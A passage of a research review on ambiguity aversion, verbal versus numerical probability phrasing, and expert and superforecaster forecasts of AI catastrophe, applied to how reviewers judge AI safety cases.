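In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) proposed that people bet differently on topics they think they understand than on a sealed urn, whose contents nobody can be an expert on. On familiar topics, they proposed, people will bet on their own judgement even though its accuracy is uncertain. In their first experiment, 55 students answered 30 general-knowledge questions, each with four possible answers, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then chose between betting on their answer and betting on a lottery whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence. For example, a student who was 75% sure could bet on the answer or on drawing a winning chip from a bag in which 75 of the 100 chips won.

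A student who dislikes ambiguity should always choose the lottery over a bet on their own answer, because the lottery's odds are exact and the student's confidence is vague. Students who played for money bet on their own answer 29% of the time when their confidence was 50% or less, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or more. For students who took part for course credit, the rates were 22% and 69%. In a repeat of the experiment, students with high confidence still bet on their own answer 70% of the time when the lottery offered a chance of winning six percentage points higher.

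Confidence and knowledge usually go together. To separate them, Heath and Tversky asked 108 students about events such as the next Oscar for best picture, where even a well-informed guess will probably be wrong. When students gave their guess less than an even chance, they preferred betting on it to a lottery with the same chance of winning 61% of the time in fields they said they knew, compared with 36% in fields they said they didn't.

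This preference can lead people to choose worse bets. In another experiment, 23 students who rated themselves strong in politics and weak in football, or the reverse, ranked bets that were equally good by their own estimates. They ranked bets on their strong subject first, the lottery second and bets on their weak subject last. Bets on the strong subject won 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the weak subject and 69% for the lottery, because the students were most overconfident about the subject they knew best.

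Heath and Tversky explain the pattern by credit and blame. Experts get credit for their knowledge when they win and can call a loss an upset, while people who bet in ignorance are thought lucky if they win and are blamed for not knowing better if they lose. The explanation is plausible, but none of their five experiments varied the credit or blame that people could expect, so it has less support than the pattern itself.

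Felt competence doesn't remove the dislike of ambiguity altogether. In three experiments, Klein, Moore and colleagues (2010) separated felt competence from ambiguity and found that each has its own effect. In one experiment, people chose a lottery with known odds over a bet on their own ability when the ambiguity in the bet came from chance rather than from doubt about their ability.

### Comparison with better-known odds

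Amos Tversky and Craig Fox argued in 1995 that people dislike ambiguity mainly when something draws their attention to how little they know. They asked students how much they would pay for a chance to win $100 by guessing the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. Students who priced two bags together offered about $24 for one with a known 50:50 mix of colours and $15 for one with an unknown mix. The aversion disappeared when separate groups priced one bag each, with both groups offering about $18.

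Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, ran similar experiments and found that the price gap shrank but did not disappear when people judged each bet separately. They describe the complete disappearance that Fox and Tversky found as "more fragile" than the general effect of comparison. *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* extends the test to trading in a market and again finds that comparison matters. The safest conclusion is that comparison increases ambiguity aversion, and that removing the comparison may not eliminate it.

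People can also become wary of unknown odds when they compare themselves with someone better informed. In the usual urn experiment, whoever filled the urn knows the mixture. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* reports an experiment in which nobody knew the ambiguous odds, and people then preferred the ambiguous bet to the known one. Heath and Tversky found a similar result with a simpler question. They asked 184 people about guessing whether a randomly chosen share would rise or fall, and 67% preferred guessing tomorrow's movement to guessing yesterday's without looking it up. The two guesses are equally hard, but other people already know what happened yesterday. Both results fit Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that wariness of unknown odds is a good habit carried over from ordinary life.

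### Answering to other people

Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, tested six explanations for why people avoid ambiguity in five experiments with money lotteries. Only one explained people's choices, which was that they expected others to evaluate their decision and so chose the less ambiguous option because it was easier to justify. According to Heath and Tversky, people avoided the box with unknown contents more when they expected others to see what was in it afterwards.

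A Hong Kong replication of the 1986 study complicates this. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews study plans before any data exist, set out the competing explanations when it approved the plan in *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance* (2022). They included the suspicion that an ambiguous option is biased against the chooser, and anticipated regret, the expectation of judging oneself harshly later. Yiu's master's thesis, *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986* (2022), reports the results from 804 American adults recruited online. The results again supported evaluation by others, with an effect of 1.41 standard deviations. But anticipated regret had a similar effect, at 1.43, and there was also strong support for the suspicion of bias, although neither had affected choices in 1986.

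Those effects are very large for psychology, whereas the basic avoidance of ambiguity in the same project was modest (a Cramér's V of 0.18, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The replication confirms that being judged by others matters, but it gives little support to Curley and colleagues' view that this matters more than the other explanations.

Accountability could lead a reviewer of an AI safety case to give a lower or a higher grade. An outside reviewer who publishes a grade under their own name may grade low for fear of being the person who approved a dangerous model. An employee whose managers want to release the model may find a high grade easier to defend.

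### The anchoring-and-adjustment model

Einhorn and Hogarth (1985), in *Ambiguity and Uncertainty in Probabilistic Inference*, modelled how ambiguity changes the estimate itself. A person starts from a figure that they have been given or have worked out, called the anchor. They then imagine other values that the probability might have and adjust towards them. If p is the anchor, the final judgement S is

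S(p) = p + θ(1 − p − p^β).

θ (theta), between 0 and 1, is the amount of ambiguity the person perceives. When θ is 0, they keep the anchor. The term 1 − p, the distance from the anchor up to 1, raises the judgement, and p^β lowers it. When β (beta) is 1, the person gives equal weight to imagined values above and below the anchor, and a smaller β gives more weight to the values below.

Suppose an expert puts the chance of a serious failure at 1%, and a reviewer perceives a little ambiguity (θ = 0.1). With β at 1, the reviewer's judgement is 0.01 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.01 − 0.01), or 10.8%. The estimate goes up because there are 99 percentage points above the anchor and only one below it. A reviewer who gives much more weight to the lower values, with β at 0.2, still arrives at 6.9%.

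With the same two settings, θ at 0.1 and β at 0.2, an anchor of 50% gives a judgement of about 46%. A bet on either colour from the unknown urn then looks worse than a bet at even odds, which matches the choice people usually make. The judgements for the two colours add up to 93%, so they can't be ordinary probabilities. The same person can therefore underestimate an ambiguous even chance and overestimate an ambiguous small one.

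Einhorn and Hogarth tested the model in four experiments on judgements, choices between gambles and insurance prices, and report that it predicted the judgements well. But it fits badly for very small probabilities. With θ still at 0.1 and β at 0.2, an anchor of one in a million becomes 9.4%, higher than the result for an anchor of 1%. A lower estimate from the expert shouldn't make a reviewer more worried, so θ would have to shrink as the anchor does, and the formula has no rule for that.

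The model also failed in Heath and Tversky's quiz experiment. It implies that people should favour their own judgement over the lottery when the probability is low and favour the lottery when it is high, but the students did the opposite. This may be because the model describes how people use an estimate that someone gives them, whereas the students were betting on something they knew.

People's judgements may shift towards the middle even when no information is missing. *Cognitive uncertainty* discusses models in which people find it hard to turn a fully stated probability into a decision, and so move towards an intermediate default. If those models are right, some reviewers would overestimate a one-in-a-thousand risk even when excellent data support the estimate.

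### Unlikely gains, losses and small amounts of ambiguity

If ambiguity raises the judged chance of unlikely events, it should make an unlikely prize more attractive and an unlikely loss more frightening. Heath and Tversky report an unpublished experiment by Parayre and Kahneman that found both effects. When the prize was $100, 74% of people preferred a chance somewhere between 0% and 15%, and 12% preferred a chance of exactly 7.5%. When the same odds applied to losing $100, 66% preferred the exact chance. For a likely loss the preference reversed again, with 47% choosing a chance between 80% and 100% and 22% choosing exactly 90%.

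Parayre and Kahneman also asked people to compare the probabilities by eye, using lengths instead of numbers. In this comparison, 47% of people judged the range from 0% to 10% to be the more likely event, while 28% chose the exact 5%. People who take the vague bet on a small prize may therefore do so because they think they are more likely to win, not because they like vagueness.

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018), in *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal*, tested the same kinds of bet on more than 500 people. They found the usual ambiguity aversion for moderately likely gains, but when bets involved losses or low probabilities, people were indifferent to ambiguity or sought it. This agrees with the earlier work on unlikely gains but not on unlikely losses, where Parayre and Kahneman had found a clear preference for known odds. A catastrophe is an unlikely loss, so the evidence from bets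 is least consistent in the case that matters most to AI reviewers.

The amount of ambiguity matters too. In *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity*, Klingebiel and Zhu (2023) gave each of 98 students eleven covered urns, each holding 100 red and black balls in a mixture decided by a die. For ten of the urns, the students also saw the results of between one and twelve trial draws. To measure aversion, the researchers found the open urn, with known contents, that each student considered as good a bet as the covered one. If a student treats red and black from the covered urn as each equivalent to a 45% chance, the two add up to 90%, and the 10 points missing from 100% are the student's aversion.

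The average shortfall was 16 points for the urn without a sample and 9 points for the urns with one. Aversion grew with the degree of ambiguity in 73 of the 98 students. Forty of them liked slight ambiguity and disliked larger amounts. Those who switched from avoiding an urn to favouring it did so at about eight draws on average. For example, someone might avoid an urn after seeing 2 red and 6 black balls but favour it after one more black ball.

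That precision is misleading, because each student's switching point comes from a line fitted to only ten urns. Across all the students, the degree of ambiguity explained about 2% of the variation in aversion. But the experiment does show that a person's reaction to having no evidence is a poor guide to how they will treat partial evidence, which is what reviewers nearly always have. When Klingebiel and Zhu predicted a student's aversion to one sampled urn from the other nine, their typical error was between 12 and 20 points. When they predicted it from the urn without a sample, the error was 26 to 29 points.

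### Pessimistic forecasts, and ambiguity versus conflict

In the urn experiments, people saw clear results even when they didn't know the odds, since every ball is either red or black. Individual test results for an AI system can be unclear, as when graders can't tell whether a model's answer would have worked. Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019) studied unclear outcomes of this kind in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*. They asked 470 North American adults to imagine running a gallery and choosing between two collections of 20 artworks. A pair of experts had checked each collection for forgeries. Some pairs agreed on every work, some were both unsure about a few, and some disagreed about a few.

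In half the tasks, participants saw a summary of the verdicts, such as that between 8 and 12 of the works were genuine. In the other half, they saw the verdict on every work, with the unclear ones marked "undetermined". They then gave their best estimate of the number of genuine works. Many chose the middle of the possible range, while many others chose the bottom, which amounts to counting every doubtful work as a forgery.

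| What the experts reported | Format | Estimates at the middle | Estimates at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on every work | Summary | 72% | 4% |
| Unsure about some | Summary | 30% | 30% |
| Disagreed about some | Summary | 23% | 34% |
| Agreed on every work | Full list | 65% | 3% |
| Unsure about some | Full list | 13% | 49% |
| Disagreed about some | Full list | 12% | 44% |

When some verdicts were unclear, people who saw the full list were more often pessimistic than people who read a summary. A second study, in which 556 people compared weather forecasters, gave similar results. About 40% of estimates were at the bottom of the range when some forecasts were ambiguous, compared with 6% when all of them were clear.

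A pessimistic estimate can be right. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, gives an example with 45 good outcomes, 15 bad ones and 40 that nobody can classify, so the true share of good outcomes is between 45% and 85%. The middle of that range is 65%, while setting the unclear cases aside gives 75%, since 45 of the 60 clear ones were good. Which estimate is better depends on why the 40 cases are unclear. The lowest estimate, 45%, is right only if all the unclear cases were bad.

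The two studies also separate ambiguity from conflict. If two forecasters both put the chance of rain between 30% and 50%, their forecasts are ambiguous but agree, whereas forecasts of exactly 30% and exactly 50% conflict. In the gallery study, 65% of choices between summarised reports favoured experts who were jointly unsure over experts who disagreed, and the preference was stronger in the weather study. But people's estimates were about equally pessimistic whether the experts were jointly unsure or disagreed. People seem to dislike relying on experts who disagree even when the disagreement doesn't make them expect a worse outcome.

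People can also see conflict where there is little or none. In an online test with usable data from 395 participants, Smithson found that large majorities saw two ranges as conflicting when one lay inside the other and both had the same midpoint. If one expert puts a risk at 2% to 4% and another puts it at 1% to 5%, they agree about the midpoint and differ only in how sure they are, but a committee chair might record a disagreement about the risk.

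Participants in the gallery and weather studies made hypothetical choices and were not paid for accuracy. Professionals might do better, and those who price insurance have been studied the most.

### Insurers pricing rare losses

Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther asked professional actuaries and other people with economic training to price insurance against losses whose probability was either well established or uncertain. In one scenario, the owner of a small business wants to insure against a $100,000 loss from claims over a defective product. The best estimate of the probability is 1%, so the expected loss is $1,000. Some participants read that they felt confident in that estimate, and others that they felt considerable uncertainty about it. Hogarth and Kunreuther report in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989) that uncertainty about the probability raised prices when the loss was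 unlikely, and more for sellers than for buyers. The effect weakened as the loss became more probable.

In 2007, Laure Cabantous tested whether 78 French actuaries priced ambiguity and conflict differently. They charged more when the probability was imprecise than when it was known, and more still when it was imprecise because experts disagreed. In a later study with Kunreuther and others, American insurers also charged more for ambiguous risks, so training and experience don't remove the reaction to ambiguity. The insurers' reaction to conflict depended on the hazard. They charged more for conflict than for imprecision when covering floods and hurricanes, but less when covering house fires.

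Heath and Tversky doubted that these prices reveal a dislike of ambiguity. They gave the defective-product scenario to 126 students and asked whether a revised estimate would probably be above, below or exactly 1%. Of the students told to feel uncertain, 75% expected it to rise, compared with 45% of those told to feel confident. Telling students to doubt the estimate had made more of them think the risk was above 1%, and anyone who thinks a loss is more likely should charge more to insure it, whether or not they dislike ambiguity.

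The shift can even be correct, because a "best estimate" of 1% may mean the single most likely value rather than the average. Suppose an actuary thinks there is a 90% chance that the true rate is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%, and the actuary should use that figure to set a price. Doubt about a small probability will often raise the average, because there is far more room above the figure than below it. Judging whether a reviewer has overreacted to ambiguity therefore requires knowing whether the developer's number was an average or a most likely value, and risk reports rarely make that clear.

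Insurers have another good reason to charge more when they are unsure of the loss rate, even if their estimate for each policy stays the same. A company with 1,000 such policies and a known loss rate of 1% expects about ten claims, give or take three. If the rate could equally well be 0.5% or 1.5%, the company still expects ten claims on average, but it will probably get about five or about fifteen. Selling more policies doesn't spread that risk, because the same error affects all of them. A sensible insurer adds a margin to the price without changing its probability estimate. A reviewer of AI risk who wants a similar margin can add it to the recommendation, where a decision-maker can see it, without raising the risk estimate.

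### Ignoring a base rate and not having one

In better-known experiments, people have a base rate and don't use it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes one in which participants read short personality sketches of people drawn at random from a group of 100. Some participants were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high in the first case as in the second. Participants gave practically the same answers in both cases because they judged only how much each sketch resembled an engineer.

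Participants used the base rate correctly when they had no sketch, and said 70% or 30%. When the sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession, they ignored the base rate and said 50%.

An experimenter can mark those answers wrong because the right number was on the page. Someone reviewing AI risk without a base rate for catastrophe can't make the mistake of ignoring it, but also can't follow the standard advice to start from it. The reviewer has to do without a prior, or state one and defend it. Similar errors are still possible. A reviewer who learns that safe models pass a test 95% of the time may conclude that a model which passes is 95% likely to be safe, which is a mistake whether or not a base rate exists. The answers of 50% to an empty sketch also suggest that people who read a long but uninformative evaluation might settle near the middle of the scale without noticing that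 they had picked a prior.

Some steps in a safety case have base rates. A developer may know how often its testers miss flaws that colleagues planted, or how often its past forecasts of a model's abilities were too low. A reviewer who ignores those figures is neglecting base rates in the ordinary sense, and a checklist could prevent this.

### From bets to grades

Most of these experiments measured which bet people took or what they would pay for it, and none asked anyone to grade an argument. Heath and Tversky showed that such choices don't always reflect beliefs about probability, since their students preferred some bets to others that they had rated equally likely to win. Similarly, one reviewer may give a safety case a lower grade than another does, even if both think the model is equally dangerous. The urn results are therefore better evidence about what reviewers will recommend than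 about the probabilities they will state.

The studies by Smithson and colleagues come closer to a reviewer's work, because participants read expert verdicts with gaps in them and gave an estimate. A reviewer who counts every inconclusive test as a failure is like the participants who counted every doubtful painting as a forgery. But nobody had a motive to leave the paintings undetermined, whereas a developer may have left a test inconclusive because it didn't want to know the answer. In that case, the pessimistic reading is better.

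Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same safety case, but tell one group about a further test whose result had been removed on the toss of a coin. The coin toss makes the gap uninformative, so both groups have the same evidence and should give the same estimate of the risk. If the group that knows about the missing result gives a higher estimate, being told about the test caused the difference. Reviewers in that group might also reasonably ask for the result before advising on release, or mark the documentation down for leaving it out, so the researchers would need to collect the estimate, the grade and the advice separately. They could then repeat the experiment with reviewers who expect their names to be published, or who read the incomplete case next to a complete one. Both conditions increased ambiguity aversion in earlier experiments, where the stakes were a few dollars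 and a bag of chips.

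## Experiments on stating probabilities in words, numbers and ranges

When reviewers report a probability, readers may misunderstand it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take that to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts the episode. AI developers also tend to rate catastrophic risk in words, so their readers can make the same mistake.

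### Two reviewers who agree on "very low"

Suppose two reviewers of a risk report both rate the risk of catastrophe "very low", but one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 10,000. The committee records agreement, although the reviewers' estimates differ by a factor of 100. If the decision-maker would accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, the first estimate is a reason not to release the model and the second is a reason to release it.

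The difference may come out later in what looks like a dispute about something else. Suppose both reviewers accept that a new test result has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of catastrophe. The first reviewer's estimate rises from 1% to about 9% and the second's from 0.01% to about 0.1%, so the first wants to change the rating and the second sees no need to. Their colleagues will probably conclude that they disagree about the test. Outsiders have the same difficulty interpreting ratings. When Anthropic moved a rating from "very low" to "low", they could see the direction of the change but not its size.

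### The climate panel's phrases

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives its probability phrases official meanings. "Very unlikely" means below 10%, "unlikely" below 33%, "likely" above 66% and "very likely" above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the phrases that way. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they might have meant.

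One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the official table of meanings at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence, with one group shown the official range and the other a narrower one.

When the sentences had no numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the official maximum of 10%. Printing a range beside the phrase lowered the median to 17%, still above the maximum, and reduced the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. Being able to open the table helped much less. Only 7.5% of the people who had it gave a range for "very unlikely" entirely below 10%, compared with 4.6% of those who didn't.

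A few sentences were awkward because the researchers had reworded them to get enough "unlikely" ones. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Double negatives like this may have confused people, but answers didn't differ systematically between sentences that used the same probability phrase, so double negatives can't explain much of the error.

The pattern also holds outside the United States. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers helped correct this. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases.

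Another remedy is to change the official meanings to fit ordinary usage. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) describes phrase lists built from the meanings people already give the words. Readers understood these lists better than the official ones. For the climate phrases, Budescu puts the rate of correct readings at about 40% with the new list and 26% with the panel's own definitions. This remedy works poorly for catastrophic risks, because people also use "very unlikely" for probabilities well above 10%. Even the panel's most extreme phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million.

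How people read a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. *Lost in Translation?* cites earlier research which found that people take the same words to mean a higher probability when the outcome is very bad, and that their readings depend on how common the event is. An AI catastrophe would be extremely bad, and readers have no base rate for it, so they may read "very low" as a much higher probability than the developer meant, and the size of the error may vary widely between readers. The climate studies didn't test the phrase "very low" or events this severe, so the size of the error for AI risk reports is unknown.

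### Brackets, tables and pop-ups

If numbers help, it matters where the writer puts them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports in one of four formats. They measured how much each person's range overlapped the official one. For example, US intelligence defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. If someone answers 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

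| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of meanings | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the reader points at the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who could open the table through a link or a pop-up did so, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. Readers of a risk report will probably neglect rating definitions in an appendix in the same way. People also varied more in how they interpreted "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than "likely" and "very likely", which is a problem for anyone describing rare harms in these words.

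Official scales also differ from one another. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the US intelligence scale but "unlikely" on the climate panel's. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses "very likely" only for 90% to 95%, while the climate panel uses it for anything above 90%. The order of word and number can matter too. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* discusses research in which "unlikely (20%)" and "20% (unlikely)" led readers to expect different outcomes.

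Analysts often dislike stating probabilities as numbers, but they can get used to it. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that spent eight years adding numbers to its verbal probabilities, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members resisted at first because they thought readers would assume the numbers came from a scientific calculation. They later accepted the practice, and their manager reported that people paid more attention to the judgements.

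### Ranges and point estimates

A single figure may look more certain than it is, and the obvious correction is to give a range. But experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this. In the first, some participants read only that the UK had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

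Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. The range also did not reduce trust in a real BBC News article, where some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% and others saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and more than 10,000 people.

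Replacing the central figure with a range is more likely to lower trust than adding a range to it. In the third experiment, people trusted the number less when they read that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000", but not significantly less when the same range followed the central figure of 116,000. However, "116,000 (±99,000)" also lowered trust, so a missing central figure can't fully explain the drop.

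It is appropriate for readers to lose some trust in a number if they hadn't realised it was uncertain, and ideally they would lose more when the range is wider. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of the range didn't make people think the unemployment figure was any more uncertain. Budescu and colleagues found that width did affect readers when the ranges were probabilities. Readers who saw narrower printed ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, 12 percentage points wide instead of 20 for "very unlikely". The results may differ because most people know that a probability runs from 0% to 100%, while few know whether 71,000 is a large error in a count of the unemployed. A range for the probability of AI catastrophe might run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and none of these experiments tested a hundredfold range of such small probabilities.

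Stating both ends of a range can change how people interpret it. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave estimates further from 50% when "unlikely" came with "0–33%" than when it came with "<33%". One likely reason is that people who see "<33%" have only one number and stay close to it. Readers of a safety case that reports an upper bound may similarly mistake the bound for the estimate, as with the 7.5% bound from the 40 failed hacking tasks.

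People may also choose the part of a range that suits them. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's existing views on climate change and gun laws affected which values in a range they thought most likely. Even a neutral reader who wants the middle of the range has to decide how to calculate it. The ordinary average of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 is about 1 in 200, but the geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the lower end and a tenth of the upper. A writer who has a particular value in mind should print it with the range.

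### What rounding costs

Verbal scales group many probabilities into one category. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, and rounded each to the middle of its category. They scored accuracy by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. For example, a 60% forecast of an event that happens scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16.

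They tried seven equal categories, like those on a scale used by intelligence analysts; three categories, like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence; and two categories, which convey about as much as a phrase like "we judge". The table gives the average increase in error.

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
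| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The percentage increases in the superforecasters' errors look large partly because the errors were so small before rounding. If a superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the error is 0.0004. Rounding 2% to the middle of the lowest of seven categories, about 7%, raises the error to 0.005, which is 13 times as large but still very small. On the typical question, rounding to seven categories increased the superforecasters' error by about 10%.

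Most forecasters therefore lose little accuracy by using seven categories. But the calculation assumes that the reader knows the middle of each category, and the climate studies show that readers often don't, so the loss from using words alone is probably larger than the table shows.

The results for low probabilities, which matter most for catastrophic risk, are mixed. Across all forecasters, rounding probabilities between 0% and 14% to about 7% slightly raised the average error but slightly lowered the error on the typical question. Under another scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes more severely, rounding improved the average too. People who said 1% were presumably often overconfident. Superforecasters, by contrast, typically lost accuracy from rounding under both rules.

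This is evidence that some people can usefully distinguish 2% from 7%, on questions that closed about 76 days later on average. It can't show that anyone can distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, because events that rare would hardly ever happen in a set of only 380 questions. A reviewer of catastrophic AI risk also can't point to a record of past catastrophe forecasts to show that they have a superforecaster's skill.

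### Do numbers suggest knowledge that nobody has?

Many intelligence professionals object to numerical probabilities on principle. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, warns that they convey "a degree of precision that does not exist", and asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) derives testable predictions from this objection. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, decision-makers who see them should be more willing to act and less willing to wait for more information.

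Researchers gave national security officials, mostly senior US military officers, fictional decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Half read the probabilities in words and half in numbers. In the main sample of 208 officials, numbers made no significant difference to overall support for acting. In a second sample of 199, who read only the hostage case, support for acting averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting averaged 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. Numbers also reduced support for acting among 1,458 members of the public. These results did not support the prediction that numbers would increase support for acting, and mostly pointed the other way.

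Officials who read the words may have been bolder simply because they thought the odds were better. One group read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the building and that, if they were there, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed. The other group read 65% and 80%, which imply a 52% chance of success overall. But people in Wintle and colleagues' study took "likely" to mean about 75%, which would raise the overall chance to 60%.

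If so, numbers could have the opposite effect on reviews of AI risk. People tend to think phrases for small probabilities mean higher probabilities than the writer intended. A reader who takes "very low" to mean 10% and then learns that the developer meant 0.1% will probably become more willing to approve the model. That is an improvement only if 0.1% is a good estimate.

The objection has more support when people have to produce the numbers themselves. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked officials and members of the public 35 questions about world affairs, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. When the researchers converted all the answers to a common scale, officials who used percentages had 14% more error than those who used phrases, because they gave more extreme answers than their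 knowledge justified. The gap shrank to 6% when the researchers assumed different meanings for the phrases, and there was no significant gap among the better-performing half of the officials.

These results are compatible with the rounding study, which took people's numerical estimates and measured what was lost by rounding them. Asking for numbers may lead weaker judges to give extreme answers, while rounding discards information in stronger judges' estimates. Training may help with the extreme answers. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

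## Surveys and tournaments on AI risk forecasts

Friedman's officials practised on questions with known answers, but researchers can't yet check forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. They have had to study those forecasts indirectly, by comparing groups of forecasters, having forecasters debate one another, changing the wording of the questions, and checking shorter-term predictions once the outcomes were known.

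### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest of these studies, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and half were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological risks or climate change. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, explained the tournament's design in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

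Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. They set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and gave cash prizes to people whose teammates found their explanations most useful. For the questions about 2100, they paid people for predicting what other participants would say.

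| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts and superforecasters agreed about the risks from asteroids and other natural causes, for which there are millions of years of data, but disagreed where there was no base rate. As Karger points out, the agreement makes it unlikely that experts simply give inflated answers to every question about a rare disaster.

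Estimates also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, according to the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The experts' median of 3% is therefore a poor guide to what any particular expert thinks.

The experts were volunteers, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI catastrophe is common in that movement. People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. That could reflect general pessimism or a reasonable belief that advanced AI would make the other dangers worse. Karger doesn't think the data can distinguish between these explanations.

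### Four months of argument

At the start, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio between the two forecasts fell only from 12 to about 8.

Even that may overstate how far people persuaded one another. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Dropouts can change a group's median even if nobody changes their mind. If five experts forecast 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%, but it falls to 3% if the two most worried leave. There is no evidence that the most worried experts were the ones who left, but Karger considers the dropout a big problem for measuring changes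 of belief. News about AI during those months could also have changed people's forecasts.

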